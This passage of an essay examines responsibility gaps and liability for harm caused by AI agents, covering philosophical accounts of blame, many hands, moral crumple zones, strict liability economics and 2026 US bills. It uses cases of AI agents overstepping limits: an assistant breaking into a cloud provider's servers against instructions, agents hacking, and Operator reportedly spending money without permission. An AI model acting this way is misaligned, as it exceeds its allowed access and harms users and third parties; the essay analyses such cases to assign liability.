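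He supports the idea with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that randomly kills one of them. The killer has no control over which victim dies, but he is plainly responsible. Good intentions don't remove responsibility either. A mountain-rescue commander might send rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger might both die. The commander may deserve no blame, but she is still what philosophers call answerable, meaning that she has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise.

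The weakness of this argument is that its probabilistic outcome, "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", covers everything that could happen after the drone takes off. Controlling that outcome amounts to controlling whether the drone goes, which is enough to make the commander answerable for sending it. Whether she deserves blame for a massacre depends on what she knew or should have known about the drone, and Himmelreich deliberately focuses on control instead of knowledge.

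The philosopher Sven Nyholm also compares machines with subordinates. If an adult and a child rob a bank and the child does most of the work, the adult is responsible because he or she started and supervised the robbery. Similarly, a self-driving car pursues goals that people have set, and other people can stop it or update its software. Nyholm thinks it is harder to say which of these people is most responsible than whether any of them is. His comparison fits a car that its manufacturer constantly monitors better than it fits Alice's assistant, which broke into a server while she slept.

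### Machines as responsible agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, questions the claim that a machine can never be responsible. He starts with companies, which he sees as agents distinct from the people in them. He sees an AI system that operates with little human input as similarly distinct from its makers and owners, and compares it to an adult, whose parents do not normally answer for what they do. If such a system causes harm even though everyone involved with it was careful, treating the system itself as responsible could cover harm for which no human is to blame.

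An AI system would have to qualify as a responsible agent before it could be blamed for harm. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for this. The agent must face a morally important choice, be able to judge the options on the evidence, and control which one it takes. An AI system might one day meet all three without feeling anything.

List and Sparrow disagree mainly about whether an agent has to be able to suffer to be held responsible. Sparrow's condition seems to exclude companies too, because a company has no feelings of its own, yet courts regularly convict and fine them. But a fine affects a company's behaviour because the people who run it want to keep its money. An AI system usually has no money and contains no people who would care about losing it. Punishing it would achieve little unless its developer also lost something, and then the developer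 would bear the responsibility.

List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022) replies that requiring moral agency is too demanding when regulators can check a system's quality in other ways. It adds that such an agreement fills a gap only by relying on existing rules about when groups are responsible, so AI would need no special rule.

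### Whether gaps exist or matter

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks that holding someone responsible involves several practices and that one can sometimes substitute for another. For example, if nobody deserves blame for a self-driving car's crash, the manufacturer may still owe the victim's family an explanation. Da Silva objects that one form of responsibility can't always make up for the absence of another. An account of how the sensors work will not satisfy a family that wants somebody to admit doing wrong.

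The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who believe in responsibility gaps haven't explained clearly when the gaps occur or why anyone should worry about them. He rejects two common reasons for worry, that gaps will have bad consequences and that they make a war unjust. The feared consequence is that people who expect no blame will take less care. They might if blame were the only thing keeping them careful, but a company that has to pay for every injury its robots cause has a reason to make them safe anyway.

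Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps occur but compare them to bridge collapses. Society tolerates the occasional collapse when the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would likewise tolerate autonomous machines if using them reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person affected, and keeps failures as rare as technology allows. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but think the comparison comes close to assuming the answer. They argue that people still disagree about what reasonable care requires for AI, whereas engineers already know what it requires for a bridge.

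In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, where a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. If two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even though neither choice was wrong. Danaher thinks that leaving some of these decisions to machines could spare people that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody will then be to blame. His argument covers few of the harms that AI agents cause, because harms such as deleting a customer's database don't involve a tragic choice. Even in the ventilator case, somebody has to decide how the machine should rank patients.

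Oimann and Tollon (2025) observe in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility itself. Long before anyone built a learning machine, philosophers disagreed about whether people can be responsible for things beyond their control. An answer would settle much of the argument over responsibility gaps.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides have concentrated too much on blame. They describe four gaps:

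| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that nobody involved with an automated car could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | A person's ability to explain their own decision to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software reached a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official's ability to explain a decision to the public | A benefits office relies on a contractor's software, and the contractor won't reveal how it works |
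| Active responsibility | People who see and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that the effect of a product on users' privacy is somebody else's concern |

These gaps have different causes, and AI that learns is only one of them. In the benefits case, the contractor's secrecy would leave the public without an explanation even if the software were simple. A law requiring the contractor to explain its software would help there, but after a crash there could still be no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust purely technical or purely legal remedies. They recommend "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and suit human abilities.

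Da Silva warns against treating the four as one problem, since solving one may not help with the others. But one can lead to another. If the developers of a booking agent never regard other firms' customers as their concern, they won't test for harm to those customers, and may later say truthfully that they didn't know of any. Whether their ignorance excuses them depends on whether they should have tested.

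### Many hands

Companies and governments produced responsibility gaps long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding individuals responsible for an outcome when many people each contributed a little to it. He was writing about government, where a bad policy may pass through dozens of offices. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person did, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets the individuals in it escape blame.

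Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that between 1985 and 1987 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. No single mistake explained the deaths. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed physical safety devices that earlier models had, and it was slow to believe reports of injuries.

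Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands. Firms assemble software from the work of many people, often over many years, and nobody feels responsible for the whole.
- Bugs. If everyone regards errors as a natural part of software, nobody has to answer for them.
- The computer as scapegoat. A clerk who says that "the computer made a mistake" ends a conversation that should have continued to the people behind the computer.
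- Ownership without liability. Companies claim full ownership of their software while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

All of these barriers affect AI agents. The terms of Alice's provider, Company Y, made users responsible for whatever its agent did, which is very close to ownership without liability. An AI agent is also a more convincing scapegoat than earlier computer systems, because it does choose between actions. According to an article on AIhub, companies use an agent's "autonomous nature" to explain failures, which diverts attention from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

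These barriers mostly make it harder to find the people who are to blame, or easier for those people to avoid answering for the harm. None of them shows that nobody is to blame. There is a true gap only if an investigator who knew everything would still find too little blame for the harm.

### A decision that nobody supported

Pettit's best-known example shows how this can happen without any machine. An employee-owned firm is considering a pay cut to fund a safety device. A committee of three votes on three questions, and the firm will go ahead only if a majority answers yes to each.

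| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Could staff bear the cut? | Own view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The firm cuts everyone's pay, although all three members thought it shouldn't. If an angry employee confronts them, each will say that they opposed the cut, and their votes prove it. If the committee had voted directly on the pay cut, it would have rejected it unanimously, even though each reason for the cut had majority support. Pettit concludes that to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold views that its members don't.

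Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examine cases like this in *Responsibility Voids* (2011), where they call a situation a void if no individual meets all the conditions for responsibility for the outcome. Da Silva explains that they distinguish three types, each matching an ordinary condition for responsibility. A void is causal if nobody's conduct made the relevant difference, epistemic if nobody knew enough, and normative if nobody had an acceptable alternative. The reasons can also differ from person to person, so nobody may be responsible when one person didn't know enough and another had no acceptable alternative.

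Every question passed by two votes to one, so each member could have stopped the pay cut by changing a single yes to a no. The cut was therefore not a causal void. Carla, for example, could have voted that the danger wasn't serious, but she believed it was, and the committee's job was to answer the questions honestly. If there is a void, it is normative, because the members could have stopped the cut only by voting dishonestly. If they voted in secret, it is also epistemic.

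One could still blame whoever chose the voting procedure. According to List, a member can be responsible for what a group does by carrying out its decision, authorising it or designing the organisation. A founder who adopted this procedure without considering that it could produce a decision every member opposed might deserve some criticism, though probably not for the whole pay cut.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that an organised group can itself be responsible, beyond the responsibility of its members. This is his answer to Pettit's example of the 1987 ferry disaster. Prosecutors tried the ferry company for manslaughter in 1990, but the case collapsed because they couldn't prove the guilt of any one person senior enough to represent the company. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a British jury can instead consider how senior managers organised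 the company's activities.

A group can be held responsible only if it can make decisions as a group. A company has directors, procedures and policies that it can change. The wholesaler and the two carriers in the cold-storage example share none of these. Their agents exchanged a few messages, but the three firms did not form a group that could have decided to act differently. Holding groups responsible can therefore close a gap in responsibility within a single firm, but not one that arises between several firms.

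### Whether AI gaps are only old problems

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that every responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to group agency. In a conference summary of the argument, *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) says that which one applies depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should think of it as a responsible collective. If it can't bear responsibility, whether or not it is a moral agent, only humans can be responsible, and the difficulty is to distribute responsibility among them. On this view, AI still adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria that developers use in training.

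A case with only one human tests the claim that responsibility gaps reduce to the problem of many hands. Suppose a hobbyist designs and builds a small robot alone, trains it on data she collected herself and lets it mow her lawn. It learns an unexpected short cut through the hedge and cuts a neighbour's foot. Matthias would still find a gap, because the hobbyist could neither predict nor control what the robot learned. Llorca Albareda could reply that the hobbyist either took an unreasonable risk and is to blame, or took a reasonable one and the injury was an accident. That reply may be right, but it relies on the argument about risk, not on the problem of many hands.

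The reduction to group agency is also doubtful, although List's description of groups as a special case of AI, with people in place of electronics, seems to support it. But he points out that a company's decisions consist of what its members do, whereas the people who build and start an AI system only cause what it does later. If such a system were responsible, it would be a new kind of individual agent, not a collective.

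Llorca Albareda's claim is much more convincing about commercial AI. Several firms contribute to almost every product, and most real disputes are about which of them should have tested, warned or supervised. The many-hands problem explains those disputes better than the difficulty of understanding machine learning does.

### Blaming the nearest person

Even if nobody is to blame for some harms, people may still blame someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and its makers.

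Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying, and it handed control back when flying was especially difficult.

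A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is harder to judge. One of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

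A person in a crumple zone can deserve some blame and still receive far too much of it. Vasquez was careless, so she was partly to blame. But Uber designed her job, which was to watch a machine that nearly always works, and people do that badly.

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether people tend to make this error, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked participants to read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian and to say how much blame each driver deserved. Each car had a main driver, who steered, and a second driver, who could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine. The researchers then varied who made a mistake:

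| Story | Main driver | Second driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad intervention | Drives correctly | Wrongly takes over and hits the pedestrian | Participants blamed the second driver more, whether human or machine |
| Missed intervention | Heads for the pedestrian | Fails to take over | Participants blamed the machine less than the human, whichever of them was steering |

People were therefore willing to blame a machine when it alone had made a mistake, and became lenient towards it only when a human had made one too. The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could be unwise.

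An experiment that uses short invented stories can't show what a jury will do after weeks of evidence. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, which fits the pattern, but it may have thought that looking for a phone on the floor was worse than designing a system that allowed it. The experiment suggests a danger in requiring a human to approve everything an agent does. If that person gets hundreds of requests a day and has ten seconds for each, their approval adds little safety and mostly determines who gets blamed.

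### Where a gap is most plausible

Someone is always to blame for harm from misuse. In the cold-storage example, the manager who used agent X against the rival had all the control and knowledge that blame requires. A misuser is to blame even if investigators fail to identify them.

A programming error can leave no individual to blame, especially if, as some people think, nobody deserves blame for a mistake they didn't notice. The maker of the booking software can still be to blame for not testing a number that starts with zero. If the maker had tested thoroughly and still missed a very obscure bug, the loss would be bad luck. It would not be a responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition, because a program that drops a digit makes no choice.

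A gap is more plausible when a single agent departs from its instructions. Alice told her assistant to ask first, but it broke into the cloud provider's servers. A person who did that would deserve severe blame. Whether anyone deserves it here depends mostly on what Company Y did. If Y's tests had revealed break-ins and it released the agent anyway, Y is to blame for taking that risk. If Y tested carefully and found nothing, it may be answerable for the harm without being blameworthy, which would leave a gap.

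In the original interaction version, someone is to blame, because both carriers, and probably the wholesaler too, were careless. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI generally creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many parties are responsible at once. This fits the three firms well. Each may think its share is too small to matter, which is a reason to examine each firm's conduct separately, as Thompson recommended.

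But a small change to the facts would leave nobody to blame. Suppose each firm had tested its agent against the other two in thousands of trials, including some with full slots, and the agents had always checked with the store. Later, an unusual sequence of ordinary messages leads all three agents to treat an old reply from the store as a new one. An employee who did that would be careless. But the agents can't deserve blame, each firm took reasonable care, and the three firms don't form a group that could be blamed.

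The gap matters more when people die. In the earlier hypothetical of two navies with autonomous patrol boats, each side kept its boats' rules secret, so neither could test how the two fleets would react to each other. If both navies tested against every behaviour they could reasonably expect, and the boats still killed a fishing crew, it may be impossible to name anyone whose fault is in proportion to those deaths. The governments would still have to explain why they sent armed boats into the strait knowing they couldn't test them against the other side's.

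## Who should pay when nobody was careless

Suppose again that the wholesaler and both carriers in the cold-storage example tested their agents thoroughly, but the agents still treated an old reply from the store as a new one. The rival has lost $90,000 and can't prove that anyone was negligent. The rival bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay.

### Where the loss could fall

The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defended that result in *The Common Law* (1881). He accepted that the state could act as everyone's insurer against accidents, but he thought moving a loss from one person to another is expensive and needs a good reason. Someone making his argument today would add that the rival can insure its own stock. The insurer would pay without finding out whose agent did what, so this is probably the cheapest way to compensate a business. But the rival would pay premiums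 for a danger that other firms created, and those firms would have no financial reason to reduce it. Many victims, such as the people whose documents Alice's assistant exposed, also have no suitable insurance.

Users benefit from an agent's work but have little control over how it behaves. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. A customer can't retrain the model to prevent this from happening again.

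Deployers are closer to the loss. A carrier earns money from its agent, decides what the agent may do without asking, and is often the first company a victim can identify. The developer knows less about cold stores, but it can fix every copy of the agent at once and spread its costs across all its customers. The law could also make an insurer pay, or create a fund that the whole industry pays into. A fund could compensate the rival even if nobody learned which agents cancelled the booking.

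### Arguments for strict liability

IMDA's working group agreed on four considerations for deciding when to impose liability: accountability, compensation, deterrence and innovation. Accountability, in the group's sense, traditionally falls on people who took on an obligation or were at fault. It doesn't single out anyone when nobody was careless, so the case for strict liability needs other support.

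Part of that support comes from fairness. The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should pay for harm when they expose others to a risk that those others don't impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a reservoir endangers the mine next door far more than the mine endangers it. On this view, a family that stores food for a wedding has a strong claim against the carriers, because the family runs no agents. The rival has a weaker claim if it also uses an agent that can cancel other people's bookings.

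Strict liability can also prevent accidents that negligence law would not. A firm avoids liability for negligence by taking the precautions a court would expect, and courts rarely expect precautions that nobody has thought of yet. A firm that has to pay for every accident saves money by discovering new precautions, or by using its agent less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, similarly argues that its model bill on strict liability would give developers of the most advanced models a powerful incentive to make them safe before release.

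Strict liability makes compensation easier to obtain. Some members of IMDA's group favoured it because victims would no longer have to trace a fault through training, system design and deployment. They also thought it could make users more confident and encourage companies to build products with a narrower purpose.

### Objections to strict liability

Other members worried about open-ended liability. Strict liability has traditionally covered dangerous activities and defective products whose scope is fairly clear, whereas harm from an agent may spread widely and unpredictably. This also makes the risk hard to insure. An insurer can cover a thousand warehouses because they are unlikely to all burn down together, but a bad update to one model could make a thousand agents fail at once.

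The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to cases involving consumers, capping the amount owed, or covering only victims within one or two hops of the agent. In Alice's case, a one-hop limit would presumably cover cloud provider Z but not Z's customers. This limit would make the risk easier to insure by leaving some of the most innocent victims uncompensated. A rule limited to consumers would not cover the rival.

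A second objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Users might supervise their agents less if the developer always paid. The law can reduce this problem by letting the developer recover money from a careless user.

Some members also objected that strict liability treats a company that invests in safety the same as one that doesn't. That is only partly true, because a safer company has fewer accidents and so pays less. But this reward can be too small when two companies share the damages, as the example below shows.

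Strict liability may also deter useful innovation. If a medical agent saves ten patients and kills one, its developer might have to pay for the death but be unable to charge for the full value of the ten lives. In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects led several American manufacturers to stop making vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a programme to compensate injured children, financed by a tax on each dose. The programme protected useful products by changing who paid for the injuries.

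### An example with two firms

Suppose two carriers run agents that cancel and rebook cold-store slots. Each carrier can take care by having its agent check with the store, which costs the carrier $8,000 a year. The expected harm to outsiders is $30,000 a year if neither carrier takes care, $18,000 if one does and $6,000 if both do.

Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives the total cost to everyone:

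- Neither takes care: 30
- One takes care: 8 + 18 = 26
- Both take care: 8 + 8 + 6 = 22

Both firms should therefore take care, but whether they do depends on the liability rule. The table shows what one firm expects to pay, including its own cost of care.

| Rule | Other firm careless: no care | Other firm careless: care | Other firm careful: no care | Other firm careful: care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
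| Strict liability, split equally | 15 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Negligence, careless firms pay | 15 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Each firm pays the whole harm | 30 | 26 | 18 | 14 |

If the firms split strict liability equally, neither takes care. Taking care costs a firm 8 and reduces the expected harm by 12, but the firm saves only 6 because it pays for half the harm. Each firm is therefore better off skipping the check, whatever the other does. Each ends up paying 15, compared with 11 if both had been careful. Victims are fully compensated but suffer five times as much harm as they would if both firms took care.

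A negligence rule solves this problem. A firm that is careless while the other is careful pays for the full harm of 18, and two careless firms pay 15 each. Taking care costs only 8, so both firms do it. But when both are careful, neither is liable, and the victims bear the remaining harm of 6.

Both firms also take care if each has to pay for the whole harm, because taking care then saves each firm the full 12 and costs it only 8. When both are careful, each pays 6, so together they pay 12 for a harm of 6. Giving victims all of this money would compensate them twice and might tempt some to exaggerate or even arrange losses, so the second payment has to go to somebody else.

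The economist Steven Shavell proposed a solution of this kind in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Under ordinary strict liability, two parties to a collision would compensate each other, so neither would face the full loss. Shavell would make them pay damages to the state instead, so that each does. People injured in collisions would have to rely on insurance for compensation. In the carriers' case the victims are outsiders, so one firm's payment could go to them and the other's to the state.

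Another rule would combine strict liability with negligence. The firms would owe the victims full compensation even if neither had been careless, and a court would divide the amount between them according to fault. A firm that was careless while the other was careful would pay all 18, while two careful firms would pay 3 each. Taking care would cost a firm 11 in total instead of 18 if the other was careful, and 8 instead of 15 if it wasn't. So both firms would take care, and the victims would recover the last 6 too.

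### What the example assumes

Negligence and the combined rule both assume that a court can tell which firms were careful. Suppose one firm is careful, and victims can prove the other's negligence only a third of the time if it is careless. Under negligence, the second firm expects to pay 18 ÷ 3 = 6 if it is careless, which is less than the 8 that care costs, so it skips the check. The chance of proof has to exceed 8/18, or about 44%, for negligence to make the firm take care. Victims may not reach that rate when the evidence is a long log that experts interpret differently. Making each firm pay for the whole harm avoids this problem, because the court only has to know that both agents contributed.

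The example also assumes that the firms use their agents a fixed amount. Suppose they could also connect the agents in a second marketplace, with the same cost of care and the same risks, and that each firm would earn 2 after paying for care. The firms would gain a total of 4 while outsiders lost 6, so the firms should stay out. Under negligence they would join anyway, because careful firms don't pay for the remaining harm. Under the combined rule they would stay out, because each would have to pay 3 if they joined.

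If each firm would earn 4 by joining, their combined gain of 8 would exceed the harm of 6, so joining would be worthwhile. But if each had to pay for the whole harm, each would lose 2 by joining, so both would stay out. Shavell's approach therefore suits car collisions better than connected agents. Drivers usually gain nothing from each other's trips, whereas firms connect their agents because both expect to benefit. The two firms could also halve their combined bill by merging, even if the merger had no other benefit.

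Finally, the example assumes that the firms can afford to pay and that victims can do nothing to protect themselves. If the rival could easily label its pallets with a warning to call before moving them, full compensation might make it less likely to do so.

### When one company pays first

IMDA's group considered a design close to the combined rule. A defined set of companies, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, would share strict liability. A victim could claim from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to how responsible each was, including how much control it had.

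Dividing the cost among companies could take years because the evidence is technical. The group therefore suggested naming one company to compensate the victim first, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the events. Members thought it would be hard to decide which companies should share the cost and which should pay first.

These decisions are even harder when agents interact, because several chains of companies can be involved, as with the three in the cold-storage example. One sensible choice would be to make the deployer whose agent took the final step pay the victim, since victims can often identify that deployer. The rival could then claim from either carrier once it had the store's record of the cancellations. That carrier would have to find out about the wholesaler's request and seek a contribution.

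Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer is liable to the people the vehicle injures, including its own user. The insurer can limit what it owes its customer if the customer altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. A victim's own carelessness can also reduce the payment.

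The insurer's claim against the manufacturer depends on ordinary law, so it may fail if the manufacturer was careful and the vehicle wasn't defective. The insurer then covers the loss through premiums. Britain has therefore chosen to make vehicle owners as a group pay for accidents that involve no fault or defect.

This works partly because vehicles have number plates and owners must normally insure them. An AI agent that finds its partners in a public directory may have neither an identifier nor an insurer. A similar rule for agents would have to require both, at least for those that can affect other people's money or property.

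Funds can cover losses that are too large for one insurer. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, nuclear power companies buy private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all the operators of large reactors contribute to a shared pool, up to a limit. A similar pool could suit AI, where one failure might affect many customers at once.

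But a fund that charges every company the same amount gives them very little reason to be careful. If 100 firms share all losses equally, a firm that reduces the harm by 12 saves only 0.12, so it would be even less willing to spend 8 than the two carriers were. The fund would need to charge firms more if they have worse accident records or riskier agents, which again requires reliable records.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

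Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes one of the most detailed cases for strict liability. He thinks negligence is too narrow a test, because a court will usually consider whether the developer skipped a particular precaution, not whether it should have trained or released the system at all. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer might take every known precaution and still create a serious risk.

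Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Training the most advanced models may not count as common use, because few companies do it, but people disagree about whether it creates that much risk. A cold-store booking agent would meet neither condition.

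Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. Suppose a developer releases a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, far more than it could pay or insure. The expected harm is $100 million. If the system is likely to cause ten smaller accidents of a related kind, a court could add $10 million to the damages for each, so the developer would pay for the larger risk in advance.

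The main difficulty is estimating the probability, because there are no past catastrophes to estimate it from. If the jury put it at one in 1,000, the extra damages would be $100 million per accident. American law would also have to change, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a smaller accident caused $1 million of harm, the $10 million award would already reach that ratio.

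### Legal personhood for AI

The law could instead make the AI system itself pay. A company is already a legal person that can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, making them "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, had considered the idea in 1992 and pointed out that an AI could carry insurance.

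Victims might benefit from having one obvious defendant. Maritime law lets some claimants sue a ship and have a court sell it, which is useful when the owner is abroad. Similarly, if an AI agent had its own account, a victim could claim compensation from that account without first proving which company behind the agent was at fault.

But an AI system has only the money that somebody gives it. If the wholesaler put $20,000 in X's account and owed nothing more, the rival would lose $70,000. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liability. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's suggestion, which the Commission did not adopt. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

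A legislature could require every artificial person to have enough insurance to protect victims, but it could just as easily require the deployer to buy that insurance without making the AI a person. Personhood also wouldn't settle how X, Y and Z should share a loss they caused together.

Some supporters of personhood want to make AI systems more likely to cooperate with people. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future systems with goals of their own would have more reason to do so if they could own property and enforce contracts. That might be a good reason to grant some rights, but granting them doesn't require releasing developers or deployers from liability.

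### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules and said it would rather rely on liability. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

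The administration has also put informal pressure on companies. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it didn't specify the consequences for companies that failed to do so.

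Lawsuits don't replace rules, because a court has to apply some rule about who pays. Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability, but under existing American law a victim of an AI agent will often have to prove negligence. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies or their users are responsible. If Congress and the courts leave the law unchanged, victims will bear much of the loss when everyone was careful.

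### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle the question. Three of these proposals differ in who would pay, for what kind of harm and under what legal standard.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers, with deployers liable in some cases | Harm from AI systems, treated as products | Reasonable care in design and warnings, kept promises, and strict liability for dangerous defects |
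| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | For developers, a failure to take reasonable precautions; for operators, knowledge or recklessness |
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Developers | Harm their agents cause | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care |

The AI LEAD Act is the oldest bill and has the most detailed text. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025 with Josh Hawley's support, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) makes a developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it took "all possible care". But for defective designs it mostly keeps the existing American test of whether a reasonable alternative design existed, so it is less strict than it first appears. It helps claimants by letting a court infer a defect from the kind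 of accident that happened.

Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek reimbursement. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss an innocent deployer on request if the developer were before the court and able to pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to limit this liability unreasonably.

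The bill's scope is very broad. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, an AI system includes tools that use "other algorithmic or computational methods" to affect decisions. That probably covers the simple pricing programs that priced the book about flies at $23.7 million. A "developer" can be anyone who owns a system for their own commercial use, so a carrier that bought its agent outright might count as one. A carrier that licensed its agent would not be liable merely for using it.

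The Hawley-Murphy bill is narrower. It responds to the difficulty of prosecuting AI companies under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, said he would not expect to bring charges over break-ins by AI agents under current law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that after several break-ins, companies can no longer claim not to know what their agents can do.

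According to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability under the bill if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Roll Call describes the tests more simply as reckless design and reckless deployment. The difference matters most for the criminal penalties, because "should have known" is close to negligence.

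Reports also differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. Hawley's press release that day, which Targeted News Service distributed, says only that they "announced" it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, refers to plans to introduce it.

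Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, goes furthest towards strict liability. She released it on 7 October as a discussion draft, to invite comments before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, taking reasonable care would not be a defence. LaCasse reports that the law professor Paul Ohm suggested a middle position at a Senate hearing, where he said strict liability should apply to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death.

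The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any proposal it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless somebody reintroduces it. Durbin is retiring from the Senate then, so the AI LEAD Act would also need a new lead sponsor.

### Whether the bills reach interaction harm

The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but not the cold-storage loss, because Y and Z were allowed to cancel bookings through their carriers' accounts and neither hacked anything.

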